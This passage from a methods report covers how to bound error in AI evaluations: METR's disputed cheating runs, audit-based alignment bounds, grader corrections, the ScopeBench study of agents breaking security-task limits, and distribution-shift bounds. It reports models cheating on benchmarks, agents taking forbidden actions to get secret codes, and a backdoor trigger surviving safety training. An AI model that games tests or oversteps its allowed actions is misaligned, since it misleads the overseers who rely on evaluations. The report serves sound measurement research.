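The time horizon usually rises with the success rates. An extra success on a long task raises it, but one on a very short task also makes the curve steeper, and if the horizon lies far beyond most of the tasks, a steeper curve can cross 50% at a shorter task length. The estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours are therefore the lowest and highest that different scoring of the disputed runs could produce only if those runs were mostly on longer tasks. This seems likely, since METR found that discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks.

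The lower figure, 11.3 hours, also depends on detecting cheating. An undetected cheat counts as an honest success and raises the figure, possibly above the honest value. Mistaking an honest success for cheating lowers it, which doesn't invalidate a lower bound. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. The upper figure doesn't depend on detection, because it counts all cheating as success.

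METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure comes from extending the curve far beyond those tasks. In the estimate that discards runs, the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end. Earlier in the year, METR had described its usual error bars as about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have had different runs to dispute.

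METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. That conclusion requires an upper bound on capability. The scoring extremes did not provide a useful one, so METR relied on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

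Longer tasks would fix the problem of range. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. But evaluators must still decide how to count cheating on longer tasks, and open-ended tasks need graders who use judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

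### Audits that only add failures

An audit can have a known direction of error even when nobody knows how thorough it was. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves this for auditors who look for failures that the usual evaluation missed. Suppose developers have found and corrected C failures, and another U remain hidden. Canale defines true alignment as the share of all these failures that developers have corrected:

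true alignment = C / (C + U)

An evaluation that cannot detect the hidden failures gives C / C, or 100%, however large U is. If auditors then find X of the hidden failures, the audited value is

audited alignment = C / (C + X)

As long as every reported failure is real, X cannot exceed U. The audited value's denominator is then no larger than the true value's, so the audited value is an upper bound on alignment.

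In Canale's toy example, C is 15 and U is 2, so true alignment is 15/17, or 88.2%. The auditors find each hidden failure with probability 0.8, so on average they find 1.6 of the two, which gives an audited value of 15 / (15 + 1.6), or 90.4%. The exact average is slightly higher, at 90.5%, because the auditors always find a whole number of failures. A natural correction is to divide the number found by the detection rate before adding it to C. The table gives the result in each case.

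| Hidden failures found | Probability | Audited alignment | After dividing by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

The corrected value averages 88.4%, much closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, but it falls below the truth 64% of the time, so it is no longer an upper bound. The uncorrected value of about 90% suits readers who need a guaranteed upper bound on alignment, while the corrected value is better for those who want the best estimate.

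The correction also needs the detection rate. Canale suggests measuring it by planting failures and counting how many the auditors find, but warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. If the auditors find 80% of planted failures but only 40% of natural ones, they will find an average of 0.8 of the two hidden failures. Dividing by the planted detection rate of 0.8 gives an estimate of one hidden failure, so the "corrected" alignment is 15/16, or about 94%. A pilot in the same paper suggests how much prior knowledge can help, although it tested removing a failure instead of finding one. Canale planted a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, in models of five sizes. Safety training removed it within 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models when the trainer did not.

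The upper bound fails if the auditors raise false alarms. If they find both hidden failures but also report one harmless case as a failure, the audited value is 15/18, or 83.3%, which is below the truth. The bound can also fail if the auditors estimate a rate from a sample instead of adding to the list of failures. An auditor who examines four of the 17 failures, including both hidden ones, will report that developers have corrected only half. Canale notes that this can happen when auditors sample the hardest cases.

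A series of valid upper bounds can still misrepresent the trend. Suppose a larger model has 15 corrected failures and 10 hidden ones, and is so much harder to audit that the detection rate drops from 80% to 16%. The auditors again find 1.6 hidden failures on average and report about 90% alignment, while true alignment has fallen from 88.2% to 60%.

If deployment brings new failures that neither developers nor auditors have seen, U grows and true alignment falls, so the audited value remains an upper bound. The bound holds only if the 15 corrections also work in deployment.

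### Correcting the flagged rate

If π is the true violation rate, a grader flags a share

flagged rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

of all outputs. The first term counts the violations it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for π gives Rogan and Gladen's correction:

π = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. If its specificity is 0.98, the corrected violation rate is 0.08 / 0.88, or 9.1%. If its specificity is 0.95, the rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. At 0.90, the rate is zero, because a grader that flags a tenth of acceptable outputs would flag 100 of 1,000 even if none were violations. Sensitivity matters much less here. With the specificity at 0.95, lowering the sensitivity to 0.8 would raise the corrected rate from 5.9% to 6.7%.

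So a small error in specificity can decide the result, and a grader's specificity depends on the mix of replies it grades. A grader might correctly clear 99% of plainly acceptable replies and 80% of borderline ones. If 5% of the acceptable replies in the labelled sample are borderline, its specificity there is about 98%. If half of them are borderline in deployment, its specificity falls to 89.5%, even though it is no worse at judging either kind. With 10% of replies flagged, evaluators who still use the 98% figure will report a violation rate of 9.1%, even though false positives alone could account for every flag.

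An outdated specificity can also make the corrected rate less accurate than the uncorrected one. If the true specificity is 0.98, the true violation rate is 9.1%, and the raw rate of 10% is off by less than a percentage point. An evaluator who corrects it with a specificity of 0.95 from another setting gets 5.9%, which is off by more than three points and makes the system look safer than it is.

Ranges for sensitivity and specificity are often easier to defend than exact figures. The corrected violation rate rises with the assumed specificity, provided that the sensitivity exceeds the flagged rate, and falls with the assumed sensitivity. The highest plausible specificity and the lowest plausible sensitivity therefore give the upper bound. If the specificity lies between 0.95 and 0.98 and the sensitivity between 0.8 and 1, the violation rate lies between 5.3% and 10.3%, before allowing for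 sampling error. If nothing is known about specificity in the new setting, evaluators can set it to 1, which raises the upper bound to 12.5%. They still need a lower limit on sensitivity in that setting, which may be hard to get if the new violations are subtler than the old ones.

The more direct remedy is to have people label outputs from the new setting and measure both rates there, but this can't be done before release because there are no deployment outputs to label. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point takes about 750 acceptable outputs. If 10% of outputs are flagged and sensitivity is 90%, that narrows the estimated violation rate to between 8.0% and 10.1%.

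### A lower bound that needs no grader

In some tests, evaluators can prove some violations without relying on a fallible grader. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents respect the limits of a security job. Each of its 30 tasks asks the agent to recover a secret code from a simulated website, but the agent can get the code only by doing something the instructions forbid. In one task, the agent may try to read a restricted helpdesk ticket but may not reassign the ticket to itself, which is the only way to reveal the code. An agent that submits the right code must therefore have broken the rules, but one that doesn't may have obeyed them or may have broken them and still failed to get the code.

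The share of runs with a correct code is therefore a lower bound on the violation rate. It relies on the design of the tasks, because the proof fails if a task accidentally leaves a permitted route to the code. For the remaining runs, a language model reads the record and looks for forbidden actions. If m is the verified share and q is the share that this grader flags among the remaining runs, the adjusted violation rate is

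m + (1 − m) × (q after Rogan and Gladen's correction)

No error by the grader can push the estimate below m, since the formula treats any negative correction as zero.

Across eight models and 1,440 runs with limits in place, the codes proved 227 violations, and the grader flagged another 331 runs. In 46 of those 331 runs, the code appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools, but the agent never submitted it. These 46 runs also prove violations, which raises the lower bound on the violation rate for all models combined from 15.8% to 19.0%.

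Caldwell and colleagues measured the grader's specificity twice. It was 65.4% on a set of 100 runs labelled by five people, which was available while the grader was being developed. An expert who had not seen the grader's verdicts then labelled 100 runs without a submitted code from the main experiment. The expert found violations in 36 of the 50 runs the grader had flagged and in none of the 50 it had not. The grader had flagged 27.3% of all such runs, so its false alarms made up about 7.6% of the total (27.3% × 14/50) and the runs it correctly cleared made up 72.7%. The specificity is then 72.7 / (72.7 + 7.6), or 90.5%.

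The table shows violation rates for four of the models. The last column applies the same formula with the earlier specificity of 65.4%.

| Model | Verified | Verified plus all flagged | Adjusted, specificity 90.5% | Adjusted, specificity 65.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9% | 45.0% | 39.2% | 18.9% |
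| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

With the earlier figure, the adjustment would have removed every unverified violation for six of the eight models. Most of the difference comes from borderline cases. Eight of the grader's nine false alarms in the first set were on runs where one or two of the five people had also seen a violation. Caldwell and colleagues used the second figure for their adjusted estimates, which they treat as a check on their main results.

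Even with the second figure, the adjustment removes all 16 runs the grader flagged for Trinity, the joint weakest model. The grader flagged 9.3% of Trinity's remaining runs, slightly less than the 9.5% that false alarms alone would produce. But the specificity is an average over all eight models. If the grader raises fewer false alarms on weak models, which may do less that looks suspicious, some of those 16 runs were real violations, though the verified 4.4% holds either way.

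The sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain, because finding no missed violations in 50 unflagged runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misses in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs. The grader's sensitivity could then be as low as about 82%. Even then, its false alarms would outnumber its misses across the models as a group, so the rate that counts every flagged run is probably too high overall.

The verified lower bound of 9.4% applies only to the benchmark. Because the tasks offer no permitted way to succeed, Caldwell and colleagues regard the violation rates as upper bounds on what an agent would do if it had one. On that assumption, Opus 4.8's deployment rate is below its benchmark rate, but it could still be above or below 9.4%. The 30.0% figure is more useful. If it is at least as high as the benchmark rate and the assumption holds, it is an upper bound on both rates, apart from sampling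 error. The assumption remains untested, and Caldwell and colleagues add that an agent might recognise the tasks as a hacking exercise and become more or less careful.

### Comparing two systems with one grader

A grader's errors partly cancel when evaluators want only the difference between two systems. If the sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the false-alarm terms are nearly equal, and subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

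flagged difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

For any grader that does better than chance, the factor in brackets is between 0 and 1, so the measured difference has the right sign but is too small on average. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 10% of its replies and another in 4%. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 13.5% and 8.4% of their replies, so the difference shrinks from 6 percentage points to 5.1 and the ratio from 2.5 to 1.6. If the grader misses some violations but never raises false alarms, the ratio stays at 2.5, because the misses reduce both rates in the same proportion.

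Epidemiologists have long relied on the rule that random misclassification pulls an association toward zero. The misclassification must be *nondifferential*, meaning that errors are equally likely in the groups being compared. Under this rule, a measured benefit is conservative evidence that safety training worked, because the true benefit is probably larger. But if an update raises the violation rate, the grader's errors make the increase look smaller, and evaluators may dismiss it as noise.

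The rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study, and a single result can err in the opposite direction. If evaluators grade 500 replies from each of the two models, the measured difference will exceed the true difference of 6 points about a third of the time. So evaluators can treat the measured difference as a lower bound only after subtracting an allowance for sampling error.

With more than two categories, misclassification can also create a difference. Suppose a test contains 1,000 mild, 1,000 moderate and 1,000 hostile prompts, and the model fails on 1% of the mild and moderate prompts and 10% of the hostile ones. If evaluators mislabel 400 hostile prompts as moderate, the failure rate for prompts labelled "moderate" is 50 in 1,400, or 3.6%, so moderate prompts look more dangerous than mild ones when they are not. Two measurements can also appear related only because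 their errors are linked. For example, the same language model might judge both how hostile a prompt is and how harmful the reply is, and a violent topic might inflate both judgements.

The most common exception for AI systems is probably that the grader's errors differ between them. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the rate of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A grader that cannot recognise cheating will favour the models that cheat more. Suppose two models can each solve 30% of a set of tasks honestly, but one cheats its way through 5% of the remaining tasks and the other through 40%. The grader gives them 33.5% and 58%, a gap of 24.5 points between equally capable models. To detect such unequal errors, evaluators need enough human labels for each model.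 The expert's check in ScopeBench covered 100 runs from eight models, or about a dozen per model, which is too few to show whether the grader's error rate was similar across models.

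## Can error in a new setting be bounded without labelled data from it?

Checking a grader in a new setting takes human labels, which are expensive, but unlabelled inputs are often plentiful. A hospital has this week's scans before anyone has diagnosed them, and a company can log messages that nobody reads. Researchers have therefore asked how much they can learn from unlabelled inputs about a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. They call labelled data from the old setting the *source* and unlabelled data from the new one the *target*. They want to know the *target error*, the share of target inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

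### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot determine the target error without restrictions on the shift. Even an evaluator who knows exactly how often each input and label occur together in the source, and how often each input occurs in the target, doesn't know the target's p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. Under their theorem, the error of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the known distributions and the assumed restrictions leave exactly one possible p(y|x). If only one is possible, the evaluator can use it to calculate the classifier's error. If two are possible, they differ on some inputs, and a classifier that always gives one of the labels whose probabilities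 differ there will have a different error under each.

Either of two common assumptions is enough to bound error without labelled target data. Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, and every input in the target also occurs in the source. Under *label shift*, the frequency of labels changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. However, the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data.

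A hypothetical filter for abusive messages flags every message with a swear word. In the source, half the messages are abusive, and swear words appear in 90% of the abusive ones and 30% of the acceptable ones. The filter is therefore wrong about 20% of messages. In the target, the share of messages with a swear word has risen from 60% to 78%. One explanation is that 80% of messages are now abusive, and swear words are as common in each kind of message as before. The filter's error is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Another is that people swear more, but messages with and without swear words are each as likely to be abusive as before. In the source, 25% of messages with a swear word were acceptable and 12.5% of those without one were abusive, so the error is now 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or about 22%.

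So the same data could occur whether the error has fallen or risen, and more unlabelled messages would not help. Without either restriction, the filter could be wrong about any share of messages from none to all. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Every method therefore needs a bridge assumption, whether or not its users state it.

### Estimating error from confidence

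Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence*, which estimates target error from the classifier's own confidence. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the highest of these can serve as a confidence score. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 labelled source inputs wrong. The evaluator finds a threshold, say 0.62, that exactly 100 of the 1,000 scores fall below, and then counts how many target inputs score below it. If 230 of 1,000 do, the estimated target error is 23%.

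On the source data, there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so the threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The error estimate is correct if these two groups are also equal in size on the target data. If the new setting produces many confident mistakes, the error estimate is too low. Garg and colleagues describe one such failure in a simple model with two features, one that indicates the class and one that only tends to accompany it. If the range of the informative feature shrinks in the target data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

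In their experiments the estimates were often good. For new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the best competing method was off by 5.8. For DistilBERT, a small language model tested as a text classifier, they were off by an average of 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 points on online comments, compared with 2.3 and 10.8 for the best competing methods.

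The method did worse when the target contained new subgroups of a familiar class, such as dog breeds missing from training. On the Living-17 dataset, the average error was 4.2 points with the same subgroups and 11.4 points with new ones. On Nonliving-26, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness to relying only on evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions the shift biases. It adds guidance from a second, broadly trained model, but this still produces an estimate, not a bound.

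### Turning disagreement into a bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tried to get an upper bound instead. Their method compares the classifier with a second one, the *critic*. For any critic c, define

Δ(c) = disagreement with the classifier on target data − disagreement with it on source data

If the critic always gave the true label, its disagreement with the classifier would equal the classifier's error. It follows that

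target error = source error + Δ(true labels)

The last term is unknown because nobody has the true labels for the target. But an evaluator can train a critic to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data, which makes Δ as large as possible. If the critic's Δ is at least as large as that of the true labels, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(critic)

Suppose the classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source inputs and 34% of target inputs. The critic's Δ is 30 points, so the bound is 40%. Rosenfeld and Garg then add an allowance for sampling error,

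√((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples and δ is the accepted probability that bad luck in sampling makes the bound fail. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 1%, the allowance is 3.4 points and the bound becomes 43.4%.

The one condition is that the critic's Δ be at least as large as the Δ of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to the bound itself, so nobody can confirm it without target labels. They believe it holds because nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained to make the classifier look as bad as possible. The critic is a linear function of the features that the classifier's network computes from each input. Earlier experiments had suggested that such functions can be accurate even under large shifts, so a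 critic could probably come close to matching the true labels. The condition can still fail if the errors in the target follow a pattern too complicated for any linear critic to reproduce.

It is also less likely to hold for *domain-adversarial* training, which makes the features of source and target inputs hard to tell apart. Any critic can be turned into a detector that guesses "target" whenever the critic and the classifier disagree. If half the inputs come from each setting, the detector is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. So if no detector using these features is right more than 55% of the time, no critic using them can have a Δ above 10 points. The bound will then be low even if the classifier makes many mistakes on the target.

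### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, with several training methods, and compared it with four other estimates that need no target labels. They built critics from all the features and also from only the *logits*, the scores the classifier gives each class before turning them into probabilities. The table shows results for models without domain-adversarial training, at δ = 1%.

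| Method | True error at or below the prediction | Average distance from true error | Average shortfall when error was understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% of cases | 10.6 points | 11.8 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Disagreement bound, full features | 100% | 28.1 | none |
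| Disagreement bound, logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| Disagreement bound, logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 8.3 | 7.2 |

The competing estimates understated the error in 70% to 88% of cases, compared with about half if they had been equally likely to be too high or too low. They were also furthest off when the true error was large. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct this apparent directional bias by scaling or shifting each estimate until it was high enough on all datasets but one, then applying the same adjustment to the dataset they had left out. The adjusted estimates came close to the intended reliability there but did not reach it, and on average they were further from the true error than the disagreement bound was.

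The disagreement bound was much more reliable, but it was loose. With logits, it was 15 points from the true error on average, so a classifier with a true error of 20% might get a bound of about 35%. Small samples caused some of the gap, since a few target sets were as small as 68 examples. With 10,000 source examples and 68 target examples, the sampling allowance alone is almost 19 points.

The last row of the table suggests that the allowance did more than cover sampling error. Without it, the bound failed in about a quarter of cases, by 7.2 points on average. Chance variation in small samples probably caused some of those failures, but others may have occurred because the critic's Δ was too small. If so, collecting more data could make the bound less reliable, because the allowance would shrink while Δ stayed too small.

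For models with domain-adversarial training, the bound computed from logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected such failures from the theory. When computed from full features, the bound held in every case and differed from the true error by 19 percentage points on average. Average thresholded confidence gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error in 18% of these cases.

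### The older divergence bounds

The disagreement bound descends from work in the 2000s on *divergences*, measures of how far apart two distributions look to a given class of classifiers. The H-divergence measures how well some classifier in the class can tell source inputs from target inputs. The later HΔH-divergence takes the largest change in disagreement between any two classifiers in the class. The resulting bounds have the form

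target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

where λ is the combined source and target error of the best single classifier in the class. They are tighter in principle than the total-variation bound, which considers every possible set of inputs and not only those that the class can pick out.

These bounds are usually too loose to use in practice, as Rosenfeld and Garg explain. They cover every classifier in the class at once, although the evaluator only cares about one. They also reach their maximum whenever the two settings can be told apart. A program can easily distinguish photographs from drawings, but a classifier trained to recognise dogs in photographs won't necessarily fail on every drawing.

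Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with a classifier that separates circles from squares by a straight line. Both divergences equal 1, so the older bounds allow an error of 100%. A straight-line critic can achieve a Δ of at most about 0.5, so the new bound is about 50% if the source error is zero. With a different classifier line, a critic can disagree with the classifier on every target input while agreeing with it on every source input. The new bound is then also 100%. This is correct because a simple labelling rule that fits the source would make the classifier wrong on every target input.

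### Two repairs that pull in opposite directions

Researchers revised the critic twice in 2025. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the original critic is too pessimistic. Where source and target overlap, training rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the classifier on similar inputs. Their method first trains a program to tell source inputs from target inputs, then gives less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. This requires the further assumption that errors within the overlap contribute no more to the classifier's target error than to its source error. They report that the bounds were tighter on several datasets and still held reliably.

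Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found the opposite fault, that the critic may not disagree enough. Rosenfeld and Garg had trained the critic on a smooth substitute for the count of disagreements, because the usual training methods need a smooth objective. The substitute rewards the critic for scoring the classifier's chosen class below the average of the other classes, but the critic disagrees as soon as it scores any one of them higher. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, a critic can optimize the substitute fully without having the largest possible Δ. The bound may then be too low, however much data the evaluator has.

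With ten classes, the flaw affects inputs that are between 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. The ideal critic under the old objective agrees with the classifier on these inputs, although disagreeing would increase Δ because they are more common in the target. The proposed replacement penalises only the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's chosen class. With two classes the objectives are equivalent, so the flaw does not affect a grader that only labels replies as violations or acceptable.

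In a repeat of the original experiments, with 130 combinations of shift and model, the new objective matched or beat the old one's Δ in almost 80% of cases. The new objective made the bounds more reliable, but with either objective they still failed more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg did not find these excess failures, possibly in part because they left domain-adversarial models out of that check, while the repeat included them.

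Marchant and colleagues also altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. When they altered half the images, the new objective gave the largest Δ in every case, but they caution that the bound's assumptions may not hold then. This matters for systems that people attack, because the argument for the condition assumes that nobody has arranged the target data to make the classifier fail.

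The proof of inconsistency also covers Mishra and Liu's objective. One repair lowers the bound and the other raises it. Without target labels, an evaluator cannot tell which resulting bound is closer to the truth for a particular shift.

### When the right answers change too

All versions of the disagreement bound described so far assume that the same input has the same correct label in both settings. A company would break this assumption if it started to count some previously acceptable messages as abusive, even if the inputs stayed the same. Mishra and Liu also derive a general form that drops the assumption and adds the λ term from the older divergence bounds. Computing λ requires target labels, so in practice they set it to zero.

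Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, set out to measure changes in inputs and in labels together. Some earlier bounds had compared the correct labels of the same input in both settings, which is meaningless for an input that only one setting contains. They instead pair each source input with target inputs close to it, using *optimal transport*, a method that finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. For a model that predicts a number, with error measured as the absolute difference from the truth, the bound is

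target error ≤ source error + L × A + B

A is the distance between paired inputs, B is the average difference between their labels, and L is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance. If the source error is 0.10, L is 0.5, A is 0.2 and B is 0.15, the target error is at most 0.10 + (0.5 × 0.2) + 0.15 = 0.35.

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) tested a revised version of the bound on enzyme data. They trained a model on 60 enzyme families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, and treated each of 120 other families as a new setting. The bound was mostly slightly above the measured error, and changes in labels accounted for much of the bound. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture, the bound was much looser but rose and fell with the error.

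However, estimating B requires labelled target data, and an evaluator with such data can measure the target error directly. The bound is therefore mainly useful for finding out whether the inputs or the labels caused a failure. The reported numbers are also estimates. In data with many dimensions, the usual estimate of A is far too high, which makes the bound looser but errs toward overstating the target error. Chen and Xia correct for this bias, which also removes some of that safety margin.

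### Accuracy on the line

Another way to predict accuracy in a new setting is to look at how earlier models did there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on source data. For many pairs of datasets the points fell close to a straight line, once both accuracies had gone through the *probit* transformation Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%:

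Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

In a linear fit on the probit scale across 1,060 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected version of the dataset. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4% across 162 models. Models built with old and new methods lay on the same line, as did models at different stages of training. The total-variation bound would have allowed the points to scatter widely.

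To correct a score, an evaluator fits a and b to earlier models and applies the line to the new one. Suppose one earlier model had a source accuracy of 80% and a target accuracy of 70%, and another had 90% and 82%. The slope b is then about 0.89, and a new model with a source accuracy of 95% should have a target accuracy of about 89%. This method needs target labels for the earlier models. If the evaluator still has those labelled inputs, running the new model on them is simpler and safer. The line is useful when only the old results survive, or when running the new model on that data is impractical.

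The corrected score is an estimate and is sometimes inaccurate. Miller and colleagues tested models on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the target data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The linear relationship also failed to hold for CIFAR-10 images with a kind of random noise added. On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those that were not, so an evaluator who fitted the line to one group would miscorrect the other group's scores.

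The relation between source and target accuracy sometimes reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and included only the versions trained for ten passes, which helps explain why earlier studies had missed it. They found reversals to varying degrees on four of five further datasets.

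Teney and colleagues attribute a reversal to a cue that helps in one setting and misleads in the other. If cows stand on grass in the source and on sand in the target, a model that relies more on the background will do better in the source and worse in the target. They also found reversals in published results on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another, a task whose training data are known to contain shortcuts. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) produced an extreme case by selecting 1,000 correctly labelled images on which better models do worse. For many standard models, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points.

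In such a case, a developer who picks the version with the highest test score will pick one of the worst for deployment. Fitting a line to a few earlier models may not reveal the problem, because the trend across models can be positive while the trend across versions of one model is negative.

### What has been tried with language models

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the disagreement bound on image classifiers, as did Marchant and colleagues. Recent work on language models has produced weaker kinds of prediction. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers 316 prediction tasks from 31 tabular datasets and finds that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabelled data is a fairly good predictor of how well it will do on a task. The paper recommends using this spread to screen possible uses, but does not suggest skipping labelled tests when the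 stakes are high.

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) used language models to predict where text classifiers would make mistakes, and ranked settings by the predicted accuracy. On the dataset where accuracy varied most between settings, the average correlation with the true ranking was above 0.62. A developer can use a ranking to decide which setting to label first, but not to determine whether the error there is acceptable.

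In principle, the disagreement bound could be applied to a language model that grades replies. The share of violations in deployment differs from the share that the grader flags by at most the grader's error rate, so

violation rate ≤ flagged rate + upper bound on the grader's error

If the grader flags 3% of replies and its error is at most 8%, the violation rate is at most 11%. That bound could be useful for common failures, but serious violations may occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Even with unlimited target data and a perfect critic, people would have to label about 9 million source replies to reduce the sampling allowance at δ = 1% to 0.1 percentage points, or 100 replies in 100,000. A sharper formula for rare events would reduce the number of labels needed, but the grader's error would still have to be tiny.

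## Do capability tests give lower bounds that carry over to real use?

Capability tests seem to give a one-sided bound without labelled deployment data. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into similar servers. If it fails the test, someone with better tools might still get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

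Let s(e) be a model's success rate on a set of tasks under elicitation method e, a particular combination of prompts, tools, budget and extra training. The model's capability C on those tasks is the best rate that any method achieves:

C = max s(e) over all methods e

C is the maximum of the s(e) values, so each s(e) is a lower bound on C without any bridge assumption. But the bound fails if evaluators measured s(e) wrongly, and it is of little use to someone who needs to know something other than C.

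### What a success proves

A customer who types plain questions may get a success rate far below C. A score achieved by skilled testers can therefore be both a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve and an overestimate of what the customer will see.

Retries are a common reason for the difference. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts. A hacker can try each answer and keep the one that works, so five attempts succeed 83% of the time. A patient who gets five diagnoses and picks one at random has a 30% chance of being right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields, this raised the average score by 17.3 percentage points over the first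 answer alone. When models got no feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A success may also be luck. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task will solve about 10% of tasks at least once in five attempts. This shows that it can sometimes solve them, but not that it can do so reliably. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider a task within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two runs, which would happen for 0.4% of tasks in this example.

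Lower bounds also cannot rank models. If one team gets 60% from model A and another gets 50% from model B, B may still be more capable. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three kinds of agent software across five models, warns that such comparisons mix the model's ability with the quality of the software around it. It also notes that METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. However, METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that undetected cheating can push an estimate above what it would be without cheating.

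Even a correctly measured success rate applies only to the benchmark and to tasks like those in it. Coding benchmarks show how much this matters, because researchers have checked both the tests and the code that passed them.

### Coding benchmarks err in both directions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a *patch*, a change to the code. The patch passes if it makes certain hidden tests succeed without breaking others. Epoch AI, a research institute, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

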